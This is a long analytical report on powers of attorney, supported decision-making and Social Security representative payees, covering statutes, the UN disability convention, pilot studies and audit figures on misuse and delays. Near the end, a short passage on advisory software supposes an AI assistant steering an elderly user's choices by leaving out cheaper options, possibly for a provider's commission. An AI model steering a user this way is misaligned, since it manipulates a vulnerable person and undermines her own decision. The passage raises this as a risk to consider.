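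The Act deliberately puts the risk of an invalid document on the principal. Illinois courts once put that risk on whoever relied on the document. In a 1994 case that Whitton describes, a man used a forged power of attorney to withdraw all of his aunt's money from Citibank, and the court made the bank bear the loss because no real power had ever existed. Illinois then changed its statute to protect anyone who relies in good faith on a document that purports to be a power of attorney. This rule is hard on a principal like the aunt, who did nothing wrong, but the drafters argue that banks would turn away many documents if they had to investigate every one at their own risk.

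### When a bank refuses the document

Banks already refuse many powers of attorney. In the national survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty getting institutions to accept them, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. If the principal still has capacity, she can usually sign the bank's own form. If she has lost capacity, lawyers told Whitton that applying for guardianship is generally quicker than suing the bank. A refusal can therefore push a family into guardianship, which the document was meant to avoid.

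Section 120 gives a bank seven business days to accept a notarised document or request supporting material, which can be a translation, a lawyer's opinion, or the agent's certification of facts under penalty of perjury. Once the bank receives what it requested, it has five more business days to accept the document. It cannot insist on its own form. If a bank refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs. States can choose a weaker version that covers only documents on a standard statutory or military form. These rules don't require websites to admit AI assistants, and some websites refuse to.

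A bank may refuse a power of attorney if, for example, it knows the power has ended or honestly believes it is invalid. It may also refuse a valid document if it reports to adult protective services, the state officials who investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, that it believes the agent may be exploiting the principal. Whitton thinks this may be the only effective way to stop an agent who has authority for a transaction but is making it for bad reasons. It also gives the decision to someone who can stop the money before it leaves. However, the clerk has no duty to look for abuse and may see only one odd withdrawal out of many.

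### Records that someone has to request

Tom has to keep records unless the document excuses him. Under section 114, he must disclose them only if a court orders it or he gets a request from Ruth, a guardian or other fiduciary acting for her, a government agency that protects people like her or, after her death, whoever handles her estate. He then has 30 days to respond, and can take another 30 if he explains in writing why he needs them.

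Ruth's daughter is not on the list. The drafters kept it short to protect the principal's privacy, since a mother with capacity may not want her children reading her bank statements. But Ruth is the person best able to check on Tom, and she can no longer ask once she loses capacity. Often there is no guardian either, because the power of attorney made one unnecessary.

Section 116 partly makes up for this by letting many more people ask a court to review the agent's conduct. They include a spouse, parent, child, likely heir or caregiver, anyone else who shows enough interest in the principal's welfare, and a bank asked to accept the document. If Ruth objects, the court must dismiss the case unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power herself. Her daughter could therefore get Tom's records, but she would have to go to court and would need some reason for suspicion before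 seeing any figures.

Virginia makes this easier by letting Ruth's daughter ask Tom directly what he has done over the past five years and inspect the records, if she believes in good faith that Ruth has lost capacity. The document can waive this right, but the Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (2026) made it harder to include a waiver without the principal noticing. For powers made since July 2026, the principal must separately sign or initial a statement that she understands the waiver and wants it even if it turns out to be against her interests.

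### The register in England and Wales

In most of the United States, a bank has no central list to check a power of attorney against. England and Wales have one, and a lasting power of attorney (the kind that survives a loss of capacity) has no effect there until a government body called the Office of the Public Guardian registers it. An independent person must also certify that the principal understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her into it.

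For more recently registered documents, the principal or agent can create an access code on a government website and give it to the bank. The bank enters the code with the principal's surname and sees an online summary of who the agents are, whether they may act separately, and whether the power is still in force. A code lasts 30 days, so the bank must ask for a new one to check again after that.

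This would solve much of Ruth's problem with revocation. Once the Office had recorded that she had revoked the power, a bank using a valid code would see that it was no longer in force, even if Tom still had a convincing copy. A bank would still miss the revocation if it checked before the Office updated its record, or if it relied on an earlier check. Registration makes forged or outdated powers harder to exploit, but it doesn't show whether a particular payment is in the principal's interest, so a dishonest agent with a valid registration would pass the check.

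### Whitton's argument about trust

Whitton mainly argues that a power of attorney protects the principal only to the extent that the agent is trustworthy, because an abusive agent usually has actual authority for what he does. Suppose Ruth's power of attorney lets her daughter make gifts, and Ruth expects her to keep giving every grandchild the same amount. After Ruth's stroke, the daughter gives only to her own children. The document authorizes each gift, and each is under the annual limit. The daughter has breached her duty to follow Ruth's expectations, but her brother would have to prove what Ruth expected, and Ruth may be unable to testify.

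The Act addresses abuse through fixed minimum duties, powers that an agent holds only if the document expressly grants them, a wide right to petition a court, and a bank's freedom to refuse a power of attorney when it suspects abuse. The express-grant requirement can prevent harm by keeping a dangerous power out of the document. The other safeguards mostly depend on somebody noticing a problem, and Whitton acknowledges that victims are often isolated.

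Carolyn Dessin, another law professor, went further and proposed that agents register with a court and file regular accounts once the principal loses capacity. Whitton objects that a court could not judge the accounts without a full inventory of the principal's property, which costs money and invades her privacy. Someone would also have to establish that she had lost capacity, and families use powers of attorney to avoid doing that in court. An agent who was stealing from her might also not file the accounts. Boxx similarly argues that thorough monitoring would turn the arrangement into guardianship under another name.

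These are good objections to routine court accounts, but they are much weaker against a register like the English one, which records that a document exists but not what the principal owns. Whitton's other reason for caution is that nobody knew how common abuse was. In one survey, 62% of lawyers estimated that 1% or less of the powers of attorney they had prepared or knew about had been misused. This may understate the problem, because lawyers mainly see clients who took advice, and may never hear what an agent did ten years later. Complaint and investigation figures provide other evidence, but they are also incomplete.

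### What the Act takes for granted about an agent

Under the Act, an agent can be an individual or an organisation, including a company. Ruth could therefore in principle name a provider as her agent, but not the provider's AI assistant. She could name neither on Form 2848.

Many of the rules depend on what somebody honestly believed or actually knew. This works for Tom, who either read Ruth's letter or did not. It is much less clear what an AI assistant knows if Ruth cancels an instruction in one conversation while a task she started in another is still running. The rule about employees has a similar gap, because when a bank's computers process a transfer without staff, there is no clerk whose knowledge could count.

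The Act also relies on the agent knowing the principal. Douglas's wife can guess what he would want because she has spent years deciding things with him. An AI assistant with access to his email might have a fuller record of his spending than his son does, and could be better at following the pattern. But the record may not include his reasons, and the assistant could easily mistake a one-off gift for one he would want to repeat.

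Finally, the Act has rules for how an agent resigns. If Tom wants to stop after Ruth has lost capacity, section 118 by default requires him to notify her guardian and any co-agent or successor. If there are none, he must tell her caregiver, someone else who cares about her welfare, or a protective agency. A provider that is not her agent has no such duty under the Act. If it shut down the assistant that had been paying Ruth's bills, people might not find out until an overdue notice arrived.

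## Supported decision-making: help without authority to decide

Suppose Ruth's stroke had been milder. She knows what she wants, but long letters confuse her and she loses track of figures. She needs someone to go through the bank's letter with her, explain what will happen if she ignores it, and come along when she tells the bank what she has decided. She may not need Tom to sign anything. In supported decision-making, a supporter gives her this help, but Ruth makes the decision and signs her own name.

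Families and friends have always helped in this way, mostly without paperwork, but laws about it are recent. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) describes countries around the world rewriting their laws to encourage the practice and reduce guardianship. Much of this follows from Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a treaty that countries negotiated between 2002 and 2006. President Obama signed it in 2009, but the Senate has never ratified it, so it has influenced American law but is not binding.

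### Article 12 and its safeguards

Under Article 12, people with disabilities have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and states must give them access to any support they need to use it. Legal capacity here covers holding rights and acting on them, so Ruth must be able to sell her house as well as own it. The article also gives people with disabilities an equal right to control their finances and get loans.

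The fourth paragraph requires safeguards against abuse. Measures relating to legal capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. They must also be proportionate, fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible, and be reviewed regularly by an independent authority or court. Much of this reads like a set of limits on guardians, which is odd because many people credit the article with abolishing guardianship.

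Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, describe a dispute during the treaty's negotiation over substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. Canada proposed letting an independent authority appoint a representative for anyone who could not decide even with support. The International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disability organisations, rejected this. When the chair asked whether "100 per cent support" was not simply deciding for someone, the Caucus replied that the 100 would become 99, then 98, and so on. The final text neither permits nor forbids substitute decision-making. Eight countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making or guardianship in some form.

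### Must all substitute decision-making end?

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says states must abolish guardianship, including partial guardianship, and that offering supported decision-making alongside it is not enough. The committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) separates legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, and holds that weak skills never justify taking legal capacity away. The committee objects even to tests of whether someone can understand and weigh the relevant information. It argues that officials apply these tests mainly to disabled people, and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

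The original comment listed three features of substitute decision-making, joined by "and": the person loses legal capacity, even if only for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's "best interests" rather than her will and preferences. In 2018 the UN Committee changed the "and" to "or", so any one feature is now enough. A representative payee falls within the corrected definition, because the Social Security Administration can appoint one over the beneficiary's objection. The definition arguably also covers an agent Ruth chose herself, if he falls back on her best interest when he does not know what she would expect.

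The Committee says that if serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. If Ruth were in a coma, her daughter could act on what she believes Ruth would have chosen. Commentators call this a facilitated decision and classify it as support. Series and Nilsson report that some of them would rather admit that the supporter is deciding, because the supporter then clearly owes fiduciary duties. That seems right, because it is harder to hold the daughter responsible for her choice if everyone treats it as Ruth's own.

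*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book on Article 12, defends substitute decisions as a last resort. It argues that the right to decide for oneself must be read with other human rights, such as health and safety, and tests the argument on hard cases. Alex, a man of 30 with an intellectual disability, refuses dental treatment out of fear that goes back to childhood abuse. Without treatment he will lose all his teeth, and good food is one of his great pleasures. Jess, who is 76 and has advanced dementia, lives with her son, whom she has always preferred to her other children. She does not object when he locks her in the laundry under the house, where the police find her malnourished and soiled.

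Alex wants two incompatible things. The psychiatrist George Szmukler would put a person's stable values ahead of a passing preference, which might justify treating Alex's teeth. But somebody then has to judge which of Alex's wishes is authentic, which is close to the kind of test the Committee rejects.

In Jess's case, the supporter she prefers is the person endangering her. The Committee would let outsiders challenge him, and some scholars who share its general view would let the state intervene whenever anyone, disabled or not, faces imminent and serious harm. These scholars therefore accept that the state may sometimes override what a person appears to want, and the remaining disagreement is about how often it may do so.

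The critics are persuasive about Jess, but the Committee has reason to fear exceptions. American law already treats full guardianship as a last resort, yet limited guardianships still seem uncommon. In practice, governments have mostly sided with the critics. As of 2018, no country had entirely abolished substitute decision-making, and the Committee was still criticizing guardianship laws in 2025, as shown in the International Disability Alliance's *Article 12 CRPD* (2025), a compilation of the Committee's remarks to states.

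### An agreement under Texas law

In 2015 Texas became the first American state to give supported decision-making agreements formal legal status. By April 2026 at least 24 states and the District of Columbia had comprehensive laws on such agreements, according to the online survey *State Supported Decision-Making Laws and Court Decisions*. Kansas joined them that year. At least 18 states, some of which also have comprehensive laws, require courts or petitioners to consider supported decision-making before guardianship. At least 40 states mention supported decision-making somewhere in their laws, including narrower ones such as rules against discrimination in organ transplants.

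Texas's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) makes an agreement valid only if it substantially follows the short form in the Act. Ruth would name her daughter as her supporter and mark yes or no for each of three areas of help: food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and financial affairs. Both would sign in front of either a notary or two witnesses aged 14 or older.

The daughter could then help Ruth obtain records, understand her options and tell other people what Ruth has decided. The form states that the supporter may not make decisions for Ruth. The daughter may help obtain only information relevant to a decision the agreement covers, and must keep it confidential. If Ruth wants her daughter to see protected medical records, Ruth attaches a separate release.

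A Texas supporter owes fiduciary duties to act in good faith, stay within the agreement, be loyal without self-interest and avoid conflicts of interest. The statute does not require ordinary care, record-keeping or an accounting. Texas is still stricter than most states. Only a few states impose fiduciary duties on supporters, many limit how much care a supporter owes, and North Dakota gives supporters immunity from negligence claims by the person they help.

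Either side can end the agreement at any time. It also ends if the state's protective services department finds that the supporter abused, neglected or exploited the person, if a court finds the supporter criminally liable for doing so, or if a guardian takes office. A relative who distrusts the supporter can therefore end the agreement by successfully petitioning for guardianship, but Ruth would then lose rights as well as her supporter.

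Anyone who receives a copy of the agreement "shall rely" on it, but unlike the rules on powers of attorney, the Act sets no penalty for a bank that refuses. It does protect people who rely on an agreement in good faith. Suppose the daughter tells the bank that Ruth has decided to move her savings to another account, when Ruth has not. The daughter has authority to pass on Ruth's choices but not to make them, and the bank may not be able to tell which she is doing, so a careful bank would ring Ruth first. If the bank moved the money in good faith, Ruth would probably have to recover it from her daughter.

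Texas also requires anyone who knows of an agreement to report the supporter if they have cause to believe the supporter is abusing or exploiting the supported person. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act does not impose such a duty on a bank clerk.

The Act is meant for adults who need help but would not count as incapacitated under guardianship law. On the Committee's view, this limit is wrong, because people with the greatest needs should also have access to support. But the limit does explain why the Texas law doesn't involve courts or require accounts, since the adults it covers are assumed to be able to notice bad help and end it.

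### Ireland and British Columbia

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, has three levels of help. A decision-making assistant, who is a human, has much the same role as a Texas supporter. A co-decision-maker makes specified decisions jointly with the person and must normally go along with her wishes unless serious harm is foreseeable. A court can appoint a decision-making representative to decide for someone who cannot decide even with a co-decision-maker.

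The checks increase with the power. Co-decision-makers and representatives must file regular reports, and co-decision-making agreements go on a register kept by a public body. The lightest agreements need no such supervision, but officials can investigate complaints about them, which Series and Nilsson think may be a more proportionate safeguard than routine review. Co-decision-making, the middle level, has no real equivalent in Texas. If Ruth's daughter were her co-decision-maker for the house, neither of them could sell it alone. The Committee wants to abolish the top level.

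British Columbia's Representation Agreement Act lets an adult appoint a representative who may help her decide or decide for her, so it does not separate supported from substitute decision-making. She can make some of these agreements even if she could not validly sign a contract. To judge whether she can make one, staff and family instead consider factors such as whether she shows approval and disapproval and whether she trusts the representative.

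If the agreement covers routine money matters, it must usually also name a monitor. The monitor can visit the person and ask the representative for accounts, and must inform the Public Guardian and Trustee, a provincial official, if the answers are unsatisfactory. An American power of attorney lacks this safeguard once Ruth can no longer ask for the records herself. She picks the monitor when she chooses the representative, so she loses less privacy than she would through a public filing. But an agreement needs no monitor if the representative is her spouse, or if she names two representatives who must act together. The payee rules also place the fewest requirements on the closest relatives.

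### What the pilots found

Pilot projects have produced encouraging but weak evidence. Pell and Mulkern (2016), in *Supported Decision Making Pilot*, followed nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities in western Massachusetts. Each chose two to ten supporters, and the nine made 72 decisions with support in a little over a year, including 19 about health care and 15 about money. The participants reported that their supporters respected their choices. Doctors and others generally acted on those choices without asking for evidence of capacity or of the supporter's role. A court ended one man's guardianship, and the evaluators found no abuse, neglect or financial exploitation resulting from the pilot.

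All nine participants were volunteers who spoke and who already had people involved in their lives, and the study had no comparison group. The law firm that helped run the pilot paid for the evaluation. Some participants also signed durable powers of attorney or health care proxies at the same time, so support was not their only protection. Nine people are far too few to estimate the risk of abuse. If one supported person in ten suffered abuse in a given year, there would still be about a 39% chance that no one in a group of nine did.

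The same report cites national survey data in which disabled adults without guardians were more likely to have ordinary jobs, friends outside the family and a say in where they lived. This does not show that guardianship caused the difference, since people with greater needs are more likely to have guardians. But need alone seems unlikely to explain why 84% of adults receiving services in Missouri had guardians and only 8% in Louisiana did, so local habit must account for some of the gap.

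Minnesota has tried support on a larger scale. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) covers the work that five organisations did with state grants from July 2024 to September 2025. They provided direct services to 567 people, 81 of whom joined a supported decision-making programme. They also helped 71 people to set up a less restrictive alternative to guardianship, regain rights under an existing guardianship or end an unnecessary one. But the organisations collected the data themselves, the figures include alternatives other than supported decision-making, and the report does not show how many of the 71 would have succeeded without their help.

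Other studies mostly describe how support works. *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) examines projects run by civil society groups in Colombia, Peru and Argentina. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 81 papers on how people with intellectual disabilities, their families and their support workers deal with everyday decisions.

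Two earlier reviews found limited evidence on the effects of supported decision-making. Kohn and Jeremy Blumenthal, whose work Series and Nilsson summarise, found little data on who uses it or what happens to them, and thought it might even disempower people by making undue influence easier. A later systematic review led by Gavin Davidson found some evidence that support improved people's skills, confidence and sense of control, but it defined supported decision-making broadly, including advance planning for mental health crises.

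Governments have not waited for better studies before funding supported decision-making. *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice* says New York's first pilot had a small, independent evaluation. The state is now paying a nonprofit nearly $8 million to expand its programme over five years, according to WAMC's *AIM Services will lead supported decision making in New York* (2026). That budget could easily cover a study that follows a comparison group.

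### Steering a decision without signing it

A supporter cannot sign for Ruth but can still strongly influence what she signs. Suppose Ruth can no longer manage the stairs at home. She could pay for a stairlift and some help, rent a flat near her friends, or move in with her daughter and pay rent. Her daughter, who is also her supporter, describes two neighbours who fell on their stairs, takes Ruth to see the flat on a wet afternoon, and never mentions the stairlift. Everything the daughter says is true. Ruth chooses her daughter's spare room and signs the papers herself.

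If Tom had arranged the move under a power of attorney, his name would be on the documents and he would have to justify the choice. Instead, the documents show an adult making her own decision. If a lawyer asked Ruth whether she agreed to the move, she would say yes.

The UN Committee recognises undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the person supported. Those signs would cover a daughter who hid the option of a stairlift because she wanted the rent. They fit poorly if she honestly thought a stairlift was dangerous and not worth discussing, although Ruth would have lost the same option. A supporter also has to leave things out, because Ruth needs help precisely when too much information confuses her, and reading her every brochure would be little use. Davidson's review found that the value of support depends heavily on how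 supporters listen and present choices, which suggests that choosing what to present is the main part of the job.

Courts can already cancel a contract or gift obtained by undue influence, but only afterwards, and usually because the victim or someone acting for her complains. If Ruth feels no pressure, she will not complain. Others could complain for her, but the Committee insists that safeguards also respect her right to take risks and make mistakes. An outsider who dislikes her decision may find it hard to tell whether it is her own mistake or the result of her daughter's influence.

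People can take some precautions before a decision. In Texas, if Ruth thinks her supporter is also the best person to provide a paid service, she can name someone else to support her in planning that service. This rule is sensible, but Ruth doesn't have to use it, and it covers only paid services. In the Massachusetts pilot, supporters included carers who lived with the person they supported, and every agreement covered living arrangements. Many participants there thought having several supporters reduced the risk of abuse. It probably does if the supporters get their information separately. If Ruth's son also relies on what his sister tells him, he is unlikely to ask about a stairlift. Connecticut has no agreement statute yet, but it has set up a working group whose tasks include protecting people from supporters' conflicts of interest (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

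### How much oversight is enough?

Critics worry about the lack of oversight. A payee goes through some vetting first, but in Texas, Ruth's supporter needs only the signatures of two witnesses, who can be teenagers. No official has to know about the agreement, and no one has to review it later, even though Article 12 calls for regular independent review. The statutes also give outsiders new protection from liability but give Ruth few new rights, since she could already ask her daughter for advice.

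Defenders reply that a supporter has much less power than a payee or guardian and so needs less supervision. Court reviews cost money, often the person's own, and intrude on her privacy. Series and Nilsson add that researchers know little about the effects of guardianship either, so it would be unfair to demand better evidence for supported decision-making. Formal recognition may also help someone exercise a right she already had, if a bank that would have insisted on a guardian now accepts her decision.

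Oversight can also punish people for ordinary mistakes that others make without losing control of their money. In 2020, a New York court refused to end a guardianship over a young man's property because he had paid too much for a used car, though it accepted that he no longer needed a guardian for personal matters. He had wanted to get to work without relying on lifts, and had asked a lawyer about undoing the sale. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2022 (Bailly, 2025).

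The defenders have the better case when the person has several people around her and can dismiss a bad supporter. Their case is much weaker when her supporter is also her only regular visitor. Requiring every supporter to file accounts with a court would be an excessive response to that problem. A monitor like those used in British Columbia, at least for large financial decisions, would add little burden, though an isolated person may have nobody to appoint.

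### Software that only advises

Software cannot be a supporter under the Texas Act, which defines a supporter as an adult. But the UN Committee counts clearer information from banks and new ways of communicating as support, and Minnesota counts technological assistance as an alternative to guardianship. An AI assistant could put the bank's letter into plain words for Ruth, list her options and draft a reply for her to send. It could do much of this with a read-only access token.

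A read-only token would not stop an assistant from steering Ruth's decisions. Researchers have begun to test how far AI assistants can steer their users. Ruth's daughter has an interest in the rent, and anyone who knows the family can take that into account. Ruth would find it much harder to learn that an assistant's provider earned a commission on stairlifts, or that the model tended to leave out cheaper options for no commercial reason. She could ask a second assistant, but if both products ran on the same model, they might well leave out the same options.

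## What audits, inspections and complaint records show

Representative payment has much fuller records than the other two arrangements, because one agency appoints every payee and an inspector general audits that agency. Most of the United States has no list of powers of attorney, so the best figures on them come from England and Wales, where a public body registers them and investigates complaints. Supported decision-making has produced almost no records of this kind.

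### What reviewers find

In a report on its monitoring, the Social Security Administration said it sent payees 2.68 million accounting forms in the 2024 fiscal year, and about 178,700 payees did not respond. The agency can interview payees who ignore the form, but it and its partners carried out only 4,018 reviews of payees that year. Seeing every non-responder in person would have taken more than forty times as many reviews. The reviews led to 55 new investigations of possible misuse, nearly all from three types of review.

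| Reason for the review | Reviews | Misuse investigations | Investigations per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 1,194 | 10 | 0.8 |
| A warning about the payee | 344 | 21 | 6.1 |
| Selection by statistical model | 2,400 | 23 | 1.0 |

Reviews that followed a warning led to an investigation about seven times as often as scheduled reviews. Reviews chosen by the model led to one only slightly more often than scheduled reviews, and with so few investigations, that difference could easily be chance. The model may still be useful, because the schedule mostly covers organisations and people with many beneficiaries, while the model is used to choose among payees with only a few, where misuse may be rarer or harder to see. To find out whether the model works, the agency would have to review some payees with few beneficiaries at random and compare the results.

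These figures can't establish that about 1% of payees misuse benefits, or support any other estimate of the rate. The reviews reached fewer than one payee in 1,400, and reviewers chose those payees because of their size, a warning or a risk score. An investigation may also clear the payee, and a review can miss misuse altogether. If Tom buys groceries with Ruth's money and takes half of them home, his receipts will look normal.

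The state protection and advocacy bodies, which review payees for the agency, belong to the National Disability Rights Network (NDRN). NDRN's *Representative Payee Review Program 2023-2024 Overview* (2025) reports 3,745 interviews with payees and 18,680 with beneficiaries, guardians and others who knew the situation. The payees in these reviews served 222,862 people, or about 60 each. The average payee serves one or two, so the reviewers evidently spend much of their time on organisations, and someone like Tom is unlikely to meet a reviewer.

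The reviewers also referred payees and beneficiaries to other help 2,018 times, more than once for every two payees they interviewed. The visits therefore seem to find unmet needs far more often than suspected theft. NDRN represents the bodies that do this work and has an interest in showing the work's value, and the count doesn't show how many referrals helped. Still, an unmet need can matter as much to a beneficiary as a missing $100, and an accounting form would probably not reveal the need.

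### Complaints that sat in a queue

Most suspicions of misuse reach the agency in other ways, such as complaints from beneficiaries, tips from outsiders or evasive answers from a payee. *Allegations of Representative Payees' Misuse of Benefits* (2023), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), examined how staff handle these suspicions. It reports that employees had recorded an average of 11,329 allegations a year since 2011. That is about 200 times the number of misuse investigations that came out of the 2024 reviews, and roughly one allegation a year for every 680 beneficiaries. However, many allegations are mistaken, and much misuse presumably leads to no allegation.

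The agency's policy requires staff to investigate an allegation immediately. The auditors found 14,877 allegations from October 2017 to September 2020 that were still pending, and drew a random sample of 100. In 81 of them, staff had not investigated properly and promptly, or had left no record of doing so. In 45 of the 81, the auditors found no sign that staff had taken even the first steps, such as contacting the beneficiary and the payee. In another 29, staff had contacted the beneficiary but never tried to contact the payee.

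In March 2020, the agency recorded an allegation of misuse that began in June 2018. Nobody had investigated it by July 2023, and the agency had paid the payee $44,474 over those five years.

From the sample, the auditors estimated that staff had mishandled 12,050 of the 14,877 pending allegations, with a 90% confidence interval of 10,921 to 12,967. They also estimated that the agency had continued to pay the payees in those cases about $186 million, with a wide interval of about $135 million to $237 million. That total covers everything the agency paid to payees under unresolved suspicion, many of whom may have spent every dollar properly.

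The 81% failure rate applies only to pending cases, which are the most likely to have gone wrong. But if those three years were typical, the agency would have received about 34,000 allegations in all, and the 12,050 would still be about a third of them, a poor result for the part of the system that responds to actual warnings.

SSA OIG blamed limited training and a lack of reminders. New employees take two courses that cover misuse allegations, but they don't have to take a refresher. The software generates an alert only when someone creates a record, so a case can stay pending indefinitely if an employee forgets it. Limited funding may also contribute. The agency put the direct cost of all its work on misuse at about $5.5 million a year, or less than $500 an allegation, though some cases involve years of bank statements.

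According to an employee, one of the agency's ten regions asked for lists of allegations more than 365 days old and used them to press for decisions. From 2011 through 2022, that region had only 4 allegations still awaiting a decision, while the other nine averaged 5,425 each. This was not an experiment, and the region may have been smaller or better run in other ways. But the gap is large and the lists take almost no work to produce, so the other regions have good reason to try them.

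Staff who face such a list may close cases just to shorten it. The auditors did not report this in that region, but when they sampled 50 completed allegations about payees with 15 or more beneficiaries, they found that staff had closed 22 without keeping ledgers, receipts or other evidence for their decision. In one more, staff had found misuse but had not yet paid the beneficiary the $1,830 owed.

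Agency policy lets staff dismiss some complaints informally, for example when a beneficiary whose needs are met complains that the payee won't buy a large-screen television. Staff had dismissed 20 of the cases this way. But their notes suggested that they had looked at financial evidence and that the person complaining generally understood what a payee was supposed to do, so those cases needed a formal decision and a proper file. Without that file, neither the auditors nor the agency's managers could tell whether the staff had been right.

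### Recovering stolen benefits

The agency guarantees to replace benefits stolen by organisations, or by individuals with 15 or more beneficiaries, which is the strongest remedy in any of the three arrangements. The auditors sampled 50 of the 111 cases in which the agency had found misuse by such payees and started to recover the money.

In 36 of the 50 cases, the agency had still not recovered $119,730 in total after an average of 50 months. Nearly all of this involved 19 organisations. For six of them, the debt did not appear in the accounting system, and for another six, the system showed a different amount from the misuse file. The records for the other seven were correct, but the agency still had not collected the money. To set up a debt, a local office had to fax or email the central accounting staff and then ask a processing centre to send the bill. One payee ignored a notice about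 $12,399 in 2018, and the agency made no further effort to collect it.

Failure to collect should not hurt the beneficiary, because the guarantee doesn't depend on collection. But in 19 of the 50 cases, the agency had also not properly replaced the money, a total of $47,035, after an average of 53 months. In 16 of these cases, the beneficiary had died and staff had not taken the required steps to find the estate. Many people with payees are old or seriously ill, so a remedy that takes four years may come too late to help them.

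People whose payee serves only a few beneficiaries don't have this guarantee unless the agency was negligent. In a separate audit of these payees, SSA OIG recommended that the agency check whether it had used every available means to recover the approximately $1.9 million at issue for 1,208 beneficiaries, and pass on whatever it collected. It also recommended that the agency finish updating its debt system so that it could collect from people who receive no benefits themselves. If Tom stole from Ruth while drawing his own Social Security pension, the agency could presumably deduct the debt from that. Collecting would be harder if he were 50 and still working.

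### Corrections since the 2023 audit

The auditors gave the agency their list of 144 problem cases in December 2021. By July 2023 it had corrected only nine. It then agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations, including dealing with the sampled cases, working through the other 14,777 pending allegations, and creating system alerts and regular reports for old cases.

Three recommendations were still open on January 29, 2026, according to SSA OIG's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026). One covered follow-up on debts owed by organisations. The other two covered the old allegations, and the agency was still considering whether and when to assign those cases to staff. About four weeks later, the Social Security Administration's *Status of Open Government Accountability Office and Office of the Inspector General* reported that the agency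 had released the cases to its processing centres and expected to finish them in April 2026. Some of the allegations dated from 2017, so even on that schedule a beneficiary could have waited more than eight years for someone to look into a complaint properly.

SSA OIG no longer lists the recommendation for alerts and regular reports among the audit's open items. That is encouraging, because alerts address the cause of the backlog and not just the old cases. But SSA sometimes closes recommendations before the auditors think it has done the work. In January 2026, SSA OIG listed 59 recommendations across the agency that SSA had agreed to and closed but that SSA OIG considered unfinished.

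SSA OIG told Congress in June 2026 that the number of unimplemented recommendations had fallen from 265 to 137 since May 2025, the lowest in over eight years, and credited SSA's new commissioner. The total covers computer security and many other subjects, so it is weak evidence about payees.

### When the payee dies

Suppose Ruth's payee, Tom, dies suddenly. The agency would usually pay Ruth directly while it looked for a new payee. It is not allowed to pay beneficiaries directly if they are under 15 or a court has found them legally incompetent. In those cases, it holds the benefits until it appoints a new payee, and staff are then supposed to release that money.

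*Benefits Withheld Pending the Selection of a Representative Payee* (2025), an audit by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, examined whether the agency paid people the benefits it had withheld while it looked for a payee. The auditors searched one of the 20 segments of the agency's main benefit record. They found 608 people whose records showed such withholding and whose payments had since resumed or ended. Of the 100 people they sampled, 54 had been paid the withheld money. Staff had failed to follow policy in the other 46 cases. In 43 of these, they had not taken the steps needed to pay the money, which the agency had kept for an average of 51 months after payments resumed or ended.

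Of the 43 people, 11 were receiving monthly benefits again, so staff knew where to send the missing money. Another 22 were alive but no longer entitled to benefits, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had tried to contact them. Nine had died. For the whole benefit record, the auditors estimated that the agency owed $10.9 million to about 5,100 people, an average of a little over $2,000 each.

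In one case, an employee suspended benefits in February 2021 after the payee died. The employee appointed a new payee in April and restarted the payments, but did not release the $2,094 that had built up in the meantime. That money was still unpaid in July 2025. The new payee may not have known about it.

The agency's system checks for forgotten benefits twice a year, but its designers did not include an alert for benefits suspended because the payee had died, which was the reason in 39 of the 43 cases. Alerts would not have solved everything, because staff mishandled all four cases that did generate one, marking two as resolved without paying anybody and leaving the other two pending. Still, the omission is surprising, because payees are often elderly relatives and their deaths are among the easiest problems to predict.

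The agency agreed to pay the people in the sample, review the rest and revise the alerts. By January 2026 it had reviewed the other 508 cases and closed that recommendation, but the auditors checked some of its work and concluded that it had not corrected the cases properly. Those 508 cases came from the same 5% of the benefit record as the sample, so even a perfect review would have left most of the estimated 5,100 people unpaid. The agency's only plan for the alerts was to identify, by the end of May 2026, what needed changing.

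Ruth's rent would have been due in March whether or not she had a payee, and a person without savings could fall behind while the agency held her money, even with no dishonest payee or disputed decision involved. A named successor would help with choosing a new payee, but someone would still have to release the benefits held between the old payee and the new one.

### Complaints in England and Wales

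The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) keeps the register of powers of attorney in England and Wales. It also investigates agents under powers of attorney, whom English law calls attorneys, and deputies, whom a court appoints to act for people who have lost capacity without making a power of attorney. The register held 10,620,245 powers at the end of March 2026, according to the *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

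During the year, people raised 13,183 concerns with the Office, 17% more than the year before. The Office directed 9,538 of them to other services and accepted 3,645 for investigation. It attributes the increase to the larger number of registered powers and to greater public awareness of its work. If that is right, the increase doesn't mean agents have become less honest.

The Office assessed the risk to the person within two working days in 97% of cases, but its investigations took an average of 198 working days, or more than nine months, against a target of 70. The previous year's average was 138. The Office closed 2,982 investigations, several hundred fewer than it opened, so active cases rose from 2,566 to 3,224, which is more than a year's work at the current pace. An agent generally keeps his authority during an investigation unless he steps down or the court intervenes, so a dishonest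 one could use that time to take more money.

Of the closed investigations, 13% led to action in the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people who lack capacity. That would be a little under 400 cases. In another 5%, the Office used an alternative to court, such as asking the agent to send a revised account a few months later. The remaining 82% needed no further action.

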